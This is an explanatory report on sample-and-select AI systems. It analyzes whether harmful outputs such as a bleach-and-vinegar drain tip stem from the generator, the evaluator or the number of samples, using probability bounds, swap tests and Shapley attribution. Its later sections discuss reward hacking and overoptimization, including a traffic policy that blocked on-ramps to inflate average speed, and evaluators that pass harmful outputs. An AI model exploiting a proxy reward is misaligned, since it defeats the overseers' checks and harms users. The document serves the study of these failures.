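# Whether misalignment comes from the generator or the evaluator in systems that sample and select

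## How systems that generate candidates and select among them work

A language model given the same prompt twice will usually produce two different answers, because it picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. In a generate-and-select system, a generator uses this variation to propose several candidate outputs, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns one that scored well. The generator is usually a language model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls its probabilities over outputs the proposal distribution. The evaluator can be a network trained to predict human approval, a language model prompted to act as a judge, a program that runs tests, or a safety filter that only accepts or rejects.

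Generator and evaluator are roles, and one network can fill both. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) defines generator-evaluator systems without assuming anything about their internals. The candidates may come from one model or several, and the evaluator may share its parameters with the generator.

The simplest version is best-of-n, in which the system draws n candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score. It needs only samples from the model, so it also works for a company that rents a model through a restricted interface and cannot retrain it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third party's in-car assistant. The gains from selection can be large. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time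 Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model helped by a step-by-step evaluator roughly matches the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of maths problems.

### One prompt, four candidates

Suppose someone tells a household assistant that their shower drain is clogged and that the bleach they poured in an hour ago didn't help, then asks what to do next. The system uses best-of-n with n = 4. The numbers below are invented.

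| Candidate | Advice | Evaluator's score | Score it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flush with plenty of water, open a window, then use a drain snake | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| B | A long, tidy set of instructions that adds vinegar to the bleach | 2.6 | −4.0 |
| C | "Maybe try a plumber." | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | Wait another hour, because bleach dissolves every clog in two | 1.3 | −0.5 |

Bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. The system returns B.

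The last column is the true reward, the quality people want. The evaluator's score, called the proxy reward, is an estimate of the true reward. Experimenters can't measure the true reward directly for thousands of outputs, so they use a substitute called the gold reward.

B entered the system only because the generator wrote it, but several changes could have stopped it. A better-trained generator might never have proposed it, a filter might have removed it before the ranking, or a better scorer might have put it below A. Drawing fewer candidates would also have made it less likely to appear. Suppose the generator writes something like B once in every twenty draws. With a single draw, the user gets the dangerous advice 5% of the time. With four draws, at least one such answer is among the candidates 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and the evaluator determines whether the user gets it. If the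 evaluator always scores such answers highest, the user gets one 18.5% of the time. If it picks at random, the rate stays at 5%. If it is perfect, the system fails only when all four candidates are bad, about six times in a million.

The generator is the same in all three cases, but both it and the evaluator contribute to the rates. If the generator never wrote such an answer, all three rates would be zero.

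Farinhas and colleagues prove the random and the perfect case in general, for any answer that counts as unacceptable. If each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, a random evaluator fails at rate ε and a perfect one at rate εⁿ. They also work out a case in between, the Mallows model, in which the evaluator's ranking is a noisy copy of the correct one. A parameter λ sets the noise, from pure chance at λ = 0 to perfection as λ grows. The failure rate is then

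([e^(−λ)(1 − ε) + ε]ⁿ − e^(−λn)) / (1 − e^(−λn)).

With ε = 0.05 and e^(−λ) = 0.5, sampling four candidates reduces the failure rate from 5% to about 1.4%. For large n, each extra candidate multiplies the rate by roughly 0.525. A perfect evaluator would produce the same proportional decline if its generator failed 52.5% of the time, so a noisy evaluator and a bad generator can affect the failure rate in much the same way. The model assumes that the noise is unbiased, so that better candidates are always more likely to be selected. It therefore doesn't cover an evaluator that favors neatly written recipes for mixing bleach and vinegar.

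### Reranking, filtering and search

Best-of-n is a form of reranking, an idea that predates large language models. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), researchers developed reranking for parsing and speech recognition, where one program produced a list of complete hypotheses and a second scoring function reordered it. The generator finishes every candidate before the evaluator scores any of them, and the system uses the scores only once, at the end. Some rerankers combine scores across candidates. Snell and colleagues, for example, add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and return the answer with the largest total, so three solutions with middling scores and the same answer can beat one high-scoring solution with a different answer.

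Some systems split the evaluator into a filter and a ranker. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes a version in which the generator again writes n complete candidates. A learned safety model scores each candidate from 0 to 1, and the system drops those below a threshold. A reward model then ranks the rest, and the system abstains if none remain. In the drain example, a working filter removes B, so the user gets A. If the filter misses B, the user still gets B, because it has the highest reward score.

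Beam search consults the score before there is an answer to score. It needs a process reward model, an evaluator that judges the steps of an unfinished solution (one that judges only finished answers is an outcome reward model). Snell and colleagues use it on competition maths problems. With four beams and a beam width of two, the procedure runs like this:

1. The generator writes four possible first steps.
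2. The process reward model scores each one.
3. The system keeps the best two and discards the others.
4. The generator writes two continuations of each survivor, which makes four partial solutions again, and the scoring repeats.

The search scores each step by estimating how likely the generator is to reach a correct answer if it continues from there. To train the scoring model, Snell and colleagues had the generator finish solutions many times from a given step and used the results to estimate whether that step was sound. The scores decide which text the generator continues, so a low early score can end a line of reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. The search stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds, and a final reranking picks the answer.

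Tree search looks further ahead. In the lookahead search that Snell and colleagues test, the generator extends each candidate step by up to k further steps, and the evaluator's score at the end of that extension becomes the score of the candidate step. Beam search is the special case k = 0, and lookahead search requires k + 1 times as much sampling. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, keeps a whole tree of partial outputs. It uses the scores and a count of earlier visits to decide which branch to explore next, and it can return to a branch it left earlier. This method uses the evaluator throughout the search, but it takes a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, ran 1,600 simulations for every move, which would be a heavy load for a large language model.

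### Where the scores come from

Many evaluators are reward models, and most reward models learn from comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one on a scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe at OpenAI. Paid labelers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary, and the team collected about 65,000 such choices. They then took a language model, gave it a new output that produces a single number r, and trained it to minimize

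−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is small when the preferred summary gets a much higher score. It is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, which takes σ of the difference in scores as the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. In the drain example, B scores 0.5 higher than A, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the evaluator predicts that about 62 in 100 labelers would prefer B. Because this is a prediction about labelers' preferences, it takes chlorine into account only if the labelers know some chemistry.

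The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A top score therefore means only that a candidate looks better than the others, and it may still be unfit to send. If all four candidates are dangerous, one of them will still be selected, which is a good reason to want a separate filter that can reject them all.

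There are several reasons the score is only a proxy, and Stiennon and colleagues measured some of them. The labels are noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The reward model also learns from a modest number of examples drawn from a narrow range of text, and it picks up biases. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time because it was biased towards longer summaries. These results concern the quality of summaries, not harm, but the same bias would favor a long and tidy answer like B.

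Evaluators that don't rely on human taste also have gaps. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that a rule-based checker may reject "120 minutes" when the answer key has "2 hours". Liu and colleagues add that even where automatic checks work, they usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out safety and tone.

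An evaluator can be accurate on average and still lead to bad choices, because selection favours high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Schweisthal and colleagues show this overoptimization on grade-school maths problems, where the winning score keeps rising with the number of candidates, n, while the share of correct answers peaks and then falls.

### How far selection moves the output

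Researchers need a way to say how hard a system has selected, and the usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the whole system returns it. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)].

Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs the system returns. With n = 1, the system is just the generator, so the divergence is zero.

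The standard expression for the KL divergence between best-of-n outputs and the generator's own distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the generator's probability that lies on outputs scoring below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n can be the winner and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the expression. Its value is 0.64 for n = 4, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of samples.

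For years researchers treated this expression as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, which is its value when the system always returns the good output. The expression grows past this limit because the derivation above assumes that no two draws coincide. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The expression can therefore be far off for short answers, but it is close to exact for long free text, where the same answer almost never comes up twice.

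The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same number for a best-of-four system that moves its users towards candidate A as for one that moves them towards B.

### Wrong, poor and harmful outputs

Misalignment here means outputs that depart from what designers and users intend. This definition is broad but not unusual. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), several definitions share a core of goals or behaviors that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts proxy metrics that fail to capture the intended goals among the sources of misalignment, and every reward model risks being such a metric. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition that separates misalignment from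 misuse, mistakes and structural risks. Under that definition, the bleach-and-vinegar answer might well count as a mistake.

A broad definition of misalignment includes outputs that are wrong, poor or harmful, and these need to be distinguished. Candidate D is wrong because it states something false about bleach, and the result is a wasted hour. Candidate C is poor because it is true but nearly useless. Candidate B is harmful. An output can have one of these properties without the others. For example, accurate instructions for making a poison are correct but harmful, while a needless refusal is poor but does little harm. Stiennon and colleagues call a summarizer that makes up facts misaligned, but they also describe its mistakes as fairly low-risk and easy to spot.

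The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence because most experiments on selection count wrong maths answers or measure a drop in reward, and few measure harm. An evaluator that catches every algebra error may still miss an answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, so applying a result about one kind of failure to another needs justification.

When B reaches the user, the fault could lie with the generator that wrote it, the evaluator that ranked it first, or the decision to draw four candidates instead of one. Where the fault lies determines where money and effort should go. Retraining a generator is expensive (Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for a model that is small by today's standards), and a company that rents its model can't do it. A new evaluator is often easier to install, though collecting the comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues' evaluator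 took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Replacing the evaluator is wasted effort if a hard enough search would find flaws in the new one too. Lowering n is free, but it gives up some of the improvement that selection was meant to provide.

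## What it means to place the fault in one component

The last step before a failure is often not its cause, so when candidate B reaches the user, the fact that the evaluator acted last is weak evidence that it was at fault. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund, and then issues it. The payment follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier. Asking a language model to read the record and identify the step at fault doesn't work well either, since the best attempts on the benchmark Shah cites find the right step about 14% of the time.

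A generator is flawed if it is likely to produce harmful candidates, or if it produces good ones so rarely that the system has nothing better to return. An evaluator is flawed if it passes harmful candidates or ranks them first. Selection pressure is a third factor that belongs to neither component.

The same evaluator can make results worse at one level of selection pressure and better at another. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied a language model that checks software patches. When the generator made one attempt per problem, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the evaluator rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. With four or more attempts, Iyengar's planning method chose a strict threshold. These figures measure problems solved, not harm, but they show that whether an evaluator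 is too strict depends partly on how many attempts the generator makes.

### The range that the generator and n allow

Suppose each candidate is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. A best-of-n system has to return something, so it must fail when all n candidates are harmful, and it can fail whenever at least one is. Therefore

pⁿ ≤ P(harmful output) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. As in the drain example, a perfect evaluator reaches the lower limit, and one that picks a harmful candidate whenever there is one reaches 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

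If p = 0.001 and n = 100, the upper limit is about 9.5%, close to the approximation np = 10%, and the lower limit is 10⁻³⁰⁰, effectively zero. So a generator that misbehaves once in a thousand draws can be part of a system that misbehaves almost once in ten, or practically never. The generator and n set the range, and the evaluator determines where in that range the system falls. With n = 1, the range is a single point, p, and the evaluator has no influence. As n grows, the range widens in both directions and the evaluator matters more.

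The upper limit is useful because it holds for any evaluator, even a malicious one. If p really is 0.001 and the designers can tolerate a 1% failure rate, they can draw ten candidates without knowing anything about the evaluator. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the general form of this limit, that best-of-n raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of n.

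These limits apply to one prompt at a time, so an average p across prompts can mislead. If one prompt in a thousand always produces harmful candidates and the rest never do, the average p is still 0.001, but the failure rate is 0.1% for every n and every evaluator that has to return something. Real generators are uneven in this way, at least for wrong answers. In data that Iyengar analyzed, a small Llama model solved the average competition maths problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution 96% of the time. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

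### The odds rule for evaluators that accept or reject

A filter is easier to analyze than a ranker. Let g be the share of candidates that are good, let t be the rate at which the filter accepts good candidates, and let f be the rate at which it accepts bad ones. A fraction gt of all candidates is good and accepted, and a fraction (1 − g)f is bad and accepted. Dividing one by the other gives

odds that an accepted output is good = g/(1 − g) × t/f.

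The first factor is the generator's odds of producing a good candidate, and the second is the rate at which the evaluator accepts good candidates divided by the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Suppose 20% of candidates are good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. The odds that an accepted output is good are then 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, so about 69% of accepted outputs are good. The table compares some possible improvements.

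| Change | Generator's odds | t/f | Accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 9 | 69% |
| Accept every good candidate | 0.25 | 10 | 71% |
| Halve false acceptances, to 5% | 0.25 | 18 | 82% |
| Double the good share, to 40% | 0.67 | 9 | 86% |
| Halve the bad share, to 40% | 1.5 | 9 | 93% |

Doubling the good share does more than halving false acceptances because it also shrinks the bad share, from 80% to 60%. Halving the bad share looks better still. If only 1% of candidates were good, doubling the good share and halving false acceptances would be worth almost the same. So whether fixing the generator or fixing the evaluator helps more depends on which improvements one counts as equal in size. The odds rule can't settle that, but comparing the money and effort each change takes might.

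Drawing more candidates does nothing for the quality of what the filter accepts. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that picks at random among accepted candidates and abstains if there are none. With s = gt + (1 − g)f for the share of candidates that pass, the chance of returning a good output is

(gt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

In the example this is 18% for one draw, 48% for four and 66% for ten, and it never exceeds 69%. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that the filter's false acceptances limit accuracy however many draws the system makes, while false rejections on their own only slow the approach to 100%, because more draws can make up for them. If the filter never rejects a good answer, the limit is g/(g + (1 − g)f).

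False acceptances are common. On a benchmark of reasoning steps, Agrawal and colleagues report that a widely used process reward model accepts 95% of correct steps and 69% of incorrect ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by less than 1.4. Their retrained version accepts 87% and 47%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9, though it rejects more correct steps. These figures cover reasoning errors and don't measure how often a safety filter passes something dangerous.

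The two factors in the odds rule multiply, so their logarithms add. But even on a logarithmic scale we can't divide the blame cleanly, because t and f are averages over some generator's outputs, and a new generator can change them. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly finds that the generator's coverage and the evaluator's error profile together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable reward.

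### The swap test

A more direct approach is to replace one component, hold everything else fixed, and see how much of the harm goes away. If H(G, E) is the rate of harmful outputs with generator G and evaluator E, the share that a replacement generator G′ removes is

[H(G, E) − H(G′, E)] / H(G, E),

and the evaluator's share is defined in the same way. Because sampling is random, each rate has to come from many runs.

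Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did something similar before modern language models existed. Their subject was a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker chose one. In this report's terms, the first two parts make up the generator and the reranker is the evaluator. Building better components would have taken a long time, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output and fed the corrections back into the system. Other workers' ratings of the final captions for 1,000 images gave these results:

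| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the top ten, so reordering those ten could not have helped. The gains from correcting each component separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, which suggests that the faults overlapped little on average.

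Correcting only the activities in the detector's list slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. In one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. A swap that makes the output worse doesn't prove that the old component was good, because another component may have adapted to its mistakes.

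Nushi and colleagues measured caption quality, not harm. Wachi and colleagues studied harmful outputs by replacing the reward model while keeping the candidates the same.

The result of any swap depends on the replacement. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) makes this point about epidemiology, where researchers estimate what fraction of deaths is due to obesity. How many deaths weight loss would prevent depends on how people lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction affect health differently. Likewise, a company could make its household assistant's generator safer by training it on better chemistry, or by making it refuse every question about drains. Both changes remove candidate B, but the refusals also remove candidate A.

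Replacing the evaluator with a perfect one is a particularly unfair test. It lowers the failure rate to pⁿ, so when n is large, almost any existing evaluator will seem to be at fault, even though nobody can install a perfect one. A realistic replacement can cause the opposite mistake if it shares the old component's weaknesses. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition maths problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Swapping one of these judges for another would leave many of the errors in place, and the test would wrongly suggest that the evaluator was not at fault. Generators also share weaknesses. Two models from different companies had per-problem success rates that correlated at 0.80.

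### Why the shares of blame can add up to more than the whole

With a 5% harmful share, four draws and an evaluator that always ranks harmful candidates first, the drain system fails 18.5% of the time. Here is what happens if we change one thing at a time:

| Change | Harmful outputs | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with a harmful share of 0.5% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Perfect evaluator | 0.0006% | more than 99.9% |
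| One draw instead of four | 5.0% | 73% |

The shares add up to about 262% because each change prevents many of the same failures. The harm required both a bad candidate and an evaluator that chose it, and extra draws made a bad candidate more likely to appear.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they attribute fractions of a disease to single causes. Levine explains that these fractions usually sum to more than 100%, because a heart attack that lower blood pressure would have prevented might also have been prevented by lower cholesterol. Classifying such a heart attack as a blood-pressure case is often arbitrary.

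One way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each component its average contribution across every order in which one could replace the components. With the generator and the evaluator from the table, there are two orders. Replacing the evaluator first removes almost all the harm and leaves no contribution for the generator. Replacing the generator first removes 16.6 percentage points and leaves 2.0 for the evaluator. Averaging the two orders gives the generator about 45% of the blame and the evaluator about 55%.

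Shah applies the Shapley value to the steps of an AI agent's run. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and roughly zero to a third, irrelevant one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the Shapley value, but holds an agent responsible only if the agent could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. On that view, a company that rents its generator and can't change it might be responsible for the choice of evaluator and of n, but not for the generator's training.

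A Shapley split is a bad guide to repairs, though it may be a fair way to divide a bill. Installing the perfect evaluator removes practically all the harm, not just the 55% that the split assigns to the evaluator. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's argument that dividing up causation is meaningless when several factors jointly determine an outcome. That seems right if the purpose is to decide what to fix. The individual swap results are more informative than any single set of shares, if one also tries the swaps in combination.

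### Three hard cases

Suppose every candidate is harmful. Then p = 1, both limits equal 1, and no evaluator that must return a candidate can help. The swap test gives the evaluator a share of zero, which suggests that the generator is at fault. But if the evaluator also prefers harmful outputs and n = 16, switching to a generator whose candidates are harmful half the time still leaves a failure rate of 99.998%, because at least one candidate is almost always harmful. Replacing both components lowers the rate to 0.0015%. Each swap alone prevents almost no failures, so the shares now add up to almost zero instead of more than 100%.

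Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses a similar situation in voting. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible. They propose degrees of responsibility, so that each supporter is less responsible for an 11–0 win than for a 6–5 win. The verdict also changes if the system can decline to answer. A good filter would then have rejected all sixteen samples and prevented the harm by itself, so the evaluator is at fault.

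An evaluator can be accurate on average but wrong about one rare output. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with two outputs, a safe one and an unsafe one that has probability ε. The safety filter wrongly passes the unsafe output, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. The chance of returning the unsafe output is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the upper limit given above. Yet the average errors are tiny. With ε = 0.001 and a filter threshold of 0.95, the filter's root-mean-square error is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the failure rate is 9.5% at n = 100 and about 95% at n = 3,000.

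In this example, correcting the evaluator's one mistake removes all the harm. So does using a generator that never writes the unsafe output, and drawing one output instead of 100 removes 99% of the harm. Under the swap test, all three are again at fault. There is still a good reason to single out the evaluator, because it clearly misjudged a specific output. But that error is hard to find in advance. If testers checked the evaluator on 500 random outputs, they would have a 61% chance of never seeing the unsafe one.

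The third case is a generator whose harmful outputs are the ones the evaluator misjudges. For example, a filter might work well except on household chemicals. One generator gives dangerous advice about household chemicals 5% of the time, and another gives equally dangerous advice about medicines 5% of the time. The filter passes all of the first generator's harmful outputs and stops all of the second's. Switching to the second generator eliminates the harm, so by the swap test, the fault is in the first generator. But the two generators are equally dangerous on their own, so the fault lies in the combination of the first generator and the filter.

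A similar effect occurs with computer programs, where the failure is a wrong program rather than a harmful one. Iyengar compared 17 generators on the same coding problems with the same test suites. The tests wrongly accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Suppose, using invented success rates, that the weak generator is right 20% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. By the odds rule, 94% of the weak generator's accepted programs are correct, against 97% of the strong one's. The accepted programs improve much less than the generator does because the stronger generator's remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

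### Accurate on which outputs?

The third case points to a deeper objection. An evaluator's accuracy depends on the distribution of outputs it judges, and in practice that distribution usually comes from a generator. When it does, an "evaluator flaw" depends partly on the generator.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in best-of-n would be the generator. The paper calls a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking happens when a system optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In best-of-n, this means the selected outputs are worse on average than a single random draw from the generator.

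Their clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives like a typical human, higher average speed is correlated with lower commuting time. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway moved freely while the others waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop forever on an on-ramp, so the proxy's failure in that situation did not affect its correlation with the true reward under normal driving.

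Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much damage can result. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behavior, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the optimized behavior has moved from the base policy. For best-of-n with no tied scores, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If r = 0.9 and the scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-four is certain to bring a true gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations. At n = 100, the penalty is larger than the proxy gain, so the bound no longer rules out a loss. The evaluator and its correlation with the truth are the same in both cases. The bound favors methods that stay close to the generator's own distribution, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction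 of outputs.

Sriraman and Block reach a related result using a different measure of error. Their ε is the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two typical generator outputs is better. They compare best-of-n with an ideal policy and bound its shortfall by a sum of two terms. One is roughly nε and grows with n, and the other reflects the generator's poor coverage of what the ideal policy would produce and shrinks as n grows. This looks like a clean division into an evaluator's part and a generator's part, but ε is itself an average over the generator's outputs. (Their result concerns how often people would prefer one output to another, so a rare catastrophe would hardly register.)

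One way to define an evaluator flaw would be to avoid mentioning any distribution. Skalse and colleagues tried something similar in 2022, when they asked when a proxy is impossible to hack. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the answer was that the proxy must be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. By that standard practically every evaluator is flawed, which is true but doesn't help us decide where to place the fault in a particular system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition and describes it as less strict.

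The objection is right about error rates, but it goes too far if it means that an evaluator can't be wrong independently of the generator. Scoring advice to use bleach with vinegar above advice to use plenty of water is a mistake whichever generator wrote the advice, and even if no generator ever writes it. How often the mistake matters depends on the generator and on n. So we can fairly say that the evaluator has a flaw, but how much harm the flaw causes depends on the whole system.

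Some apparent evaluator flaws also come from settings. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on maths answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With the same acceptance threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models generally scored the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong, so a threshold that suited the smaller model was too lenient for the larger one. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedies are better tests or a different generator.

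## How true quality changes as selection against a reward model grows

To find out when selection has gone too far, researchers have to compare proxy and gold rewards at many values of n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following models. A generator produced pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices and kept the rest for validation. They then ran best-of-n with the small models as the proxy and recorded the gold score of each selected answer.

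The average gold score rose with n at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Both scores measure the general quality of answers, not harm.

### The curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's own. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score over a single random draw closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

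where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. For small d the gain is roughly αd, and the βd² term takes over as d grows. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak, but it is the location.) The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence.

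The table uses the standard expression for KL, log n − (n − 1)/n, and two invented coefficients, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15.

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

With these numbers, 60,000 candidates do about as well as four. But the gain declines slowly past the peak: drawing 1,000 candidates instead of the ideal 150 reduces it by only 5%, and it doesn't disappear until n reaches about 24 million. The best n is also hard to estimate, because it depends exponentially on the coefficients. If β were a tenth smaller, the best n would rise from about 150 to about 380.

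Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This was a real prediction, but the extrapolation was shorter than it sounds, because multiplying n by 60 increases d by only 30%.

The KL values are less certain, because the expression is only an upper bound. At n = 60,000, Beirami and colleagues' proof guarantees an error below 0.1 only if no single output has a probability above about one in 70 billion, and short answers are surely more likely than that. As a result, d may overstate how far the outputs have moved, but this doesn't affect the fit, because d was computed from n alone.

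Best-of-n itself doesn't seem to be the main problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest gain in a given reward that any method could achieve at a given KL divergence. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to that limit. So the procedure is good at finding outputs that the evaluator scores highly, and the remaining question is whether those outputs are actually better.

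### One riddle at seven settings

The curves are smooth when averaged over many prompts but not for single prompts. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a proxy of only 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
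| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The generator produced the right answer within ten draws. Increasing n kept the sponge among the candidates but added wrong answers that the proxy scored higher. The evaluator seems to be at fault here, although the generator contributed to the error by writing the sentence about the tornado.

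In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, so the gold reward is wrong too. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a large one, so the curves don't show mistakes that both make. In a forum post about the paper, leogao (the username of its first author) writes that the mismatch between labels and what people want is plausibly most of the difficulty in specifying good goals for AI, and that this setup doesn't capture it.

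### Changing the evaluator, then the generator

Gao and colleagues first varied the size of the reward model, keeping the 1.2-billion-parameter generator and the number of comparisons fixed. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality peaked at a higher level and after more selection.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it considerably.

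They then kept a 12-million-parameter reward model as the evaluator and compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which comes close to the swap test. The larger generator wrote better answers initially and gained less from selection. But both generators' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

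This surprised the researchers, who had expected a stronger generator to find the evaluator's mistakes sooner, so that its gold score would peak earlier. One explanation they offer is that a larger generator is a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, which doesn't make it better at exploiting a reward model.

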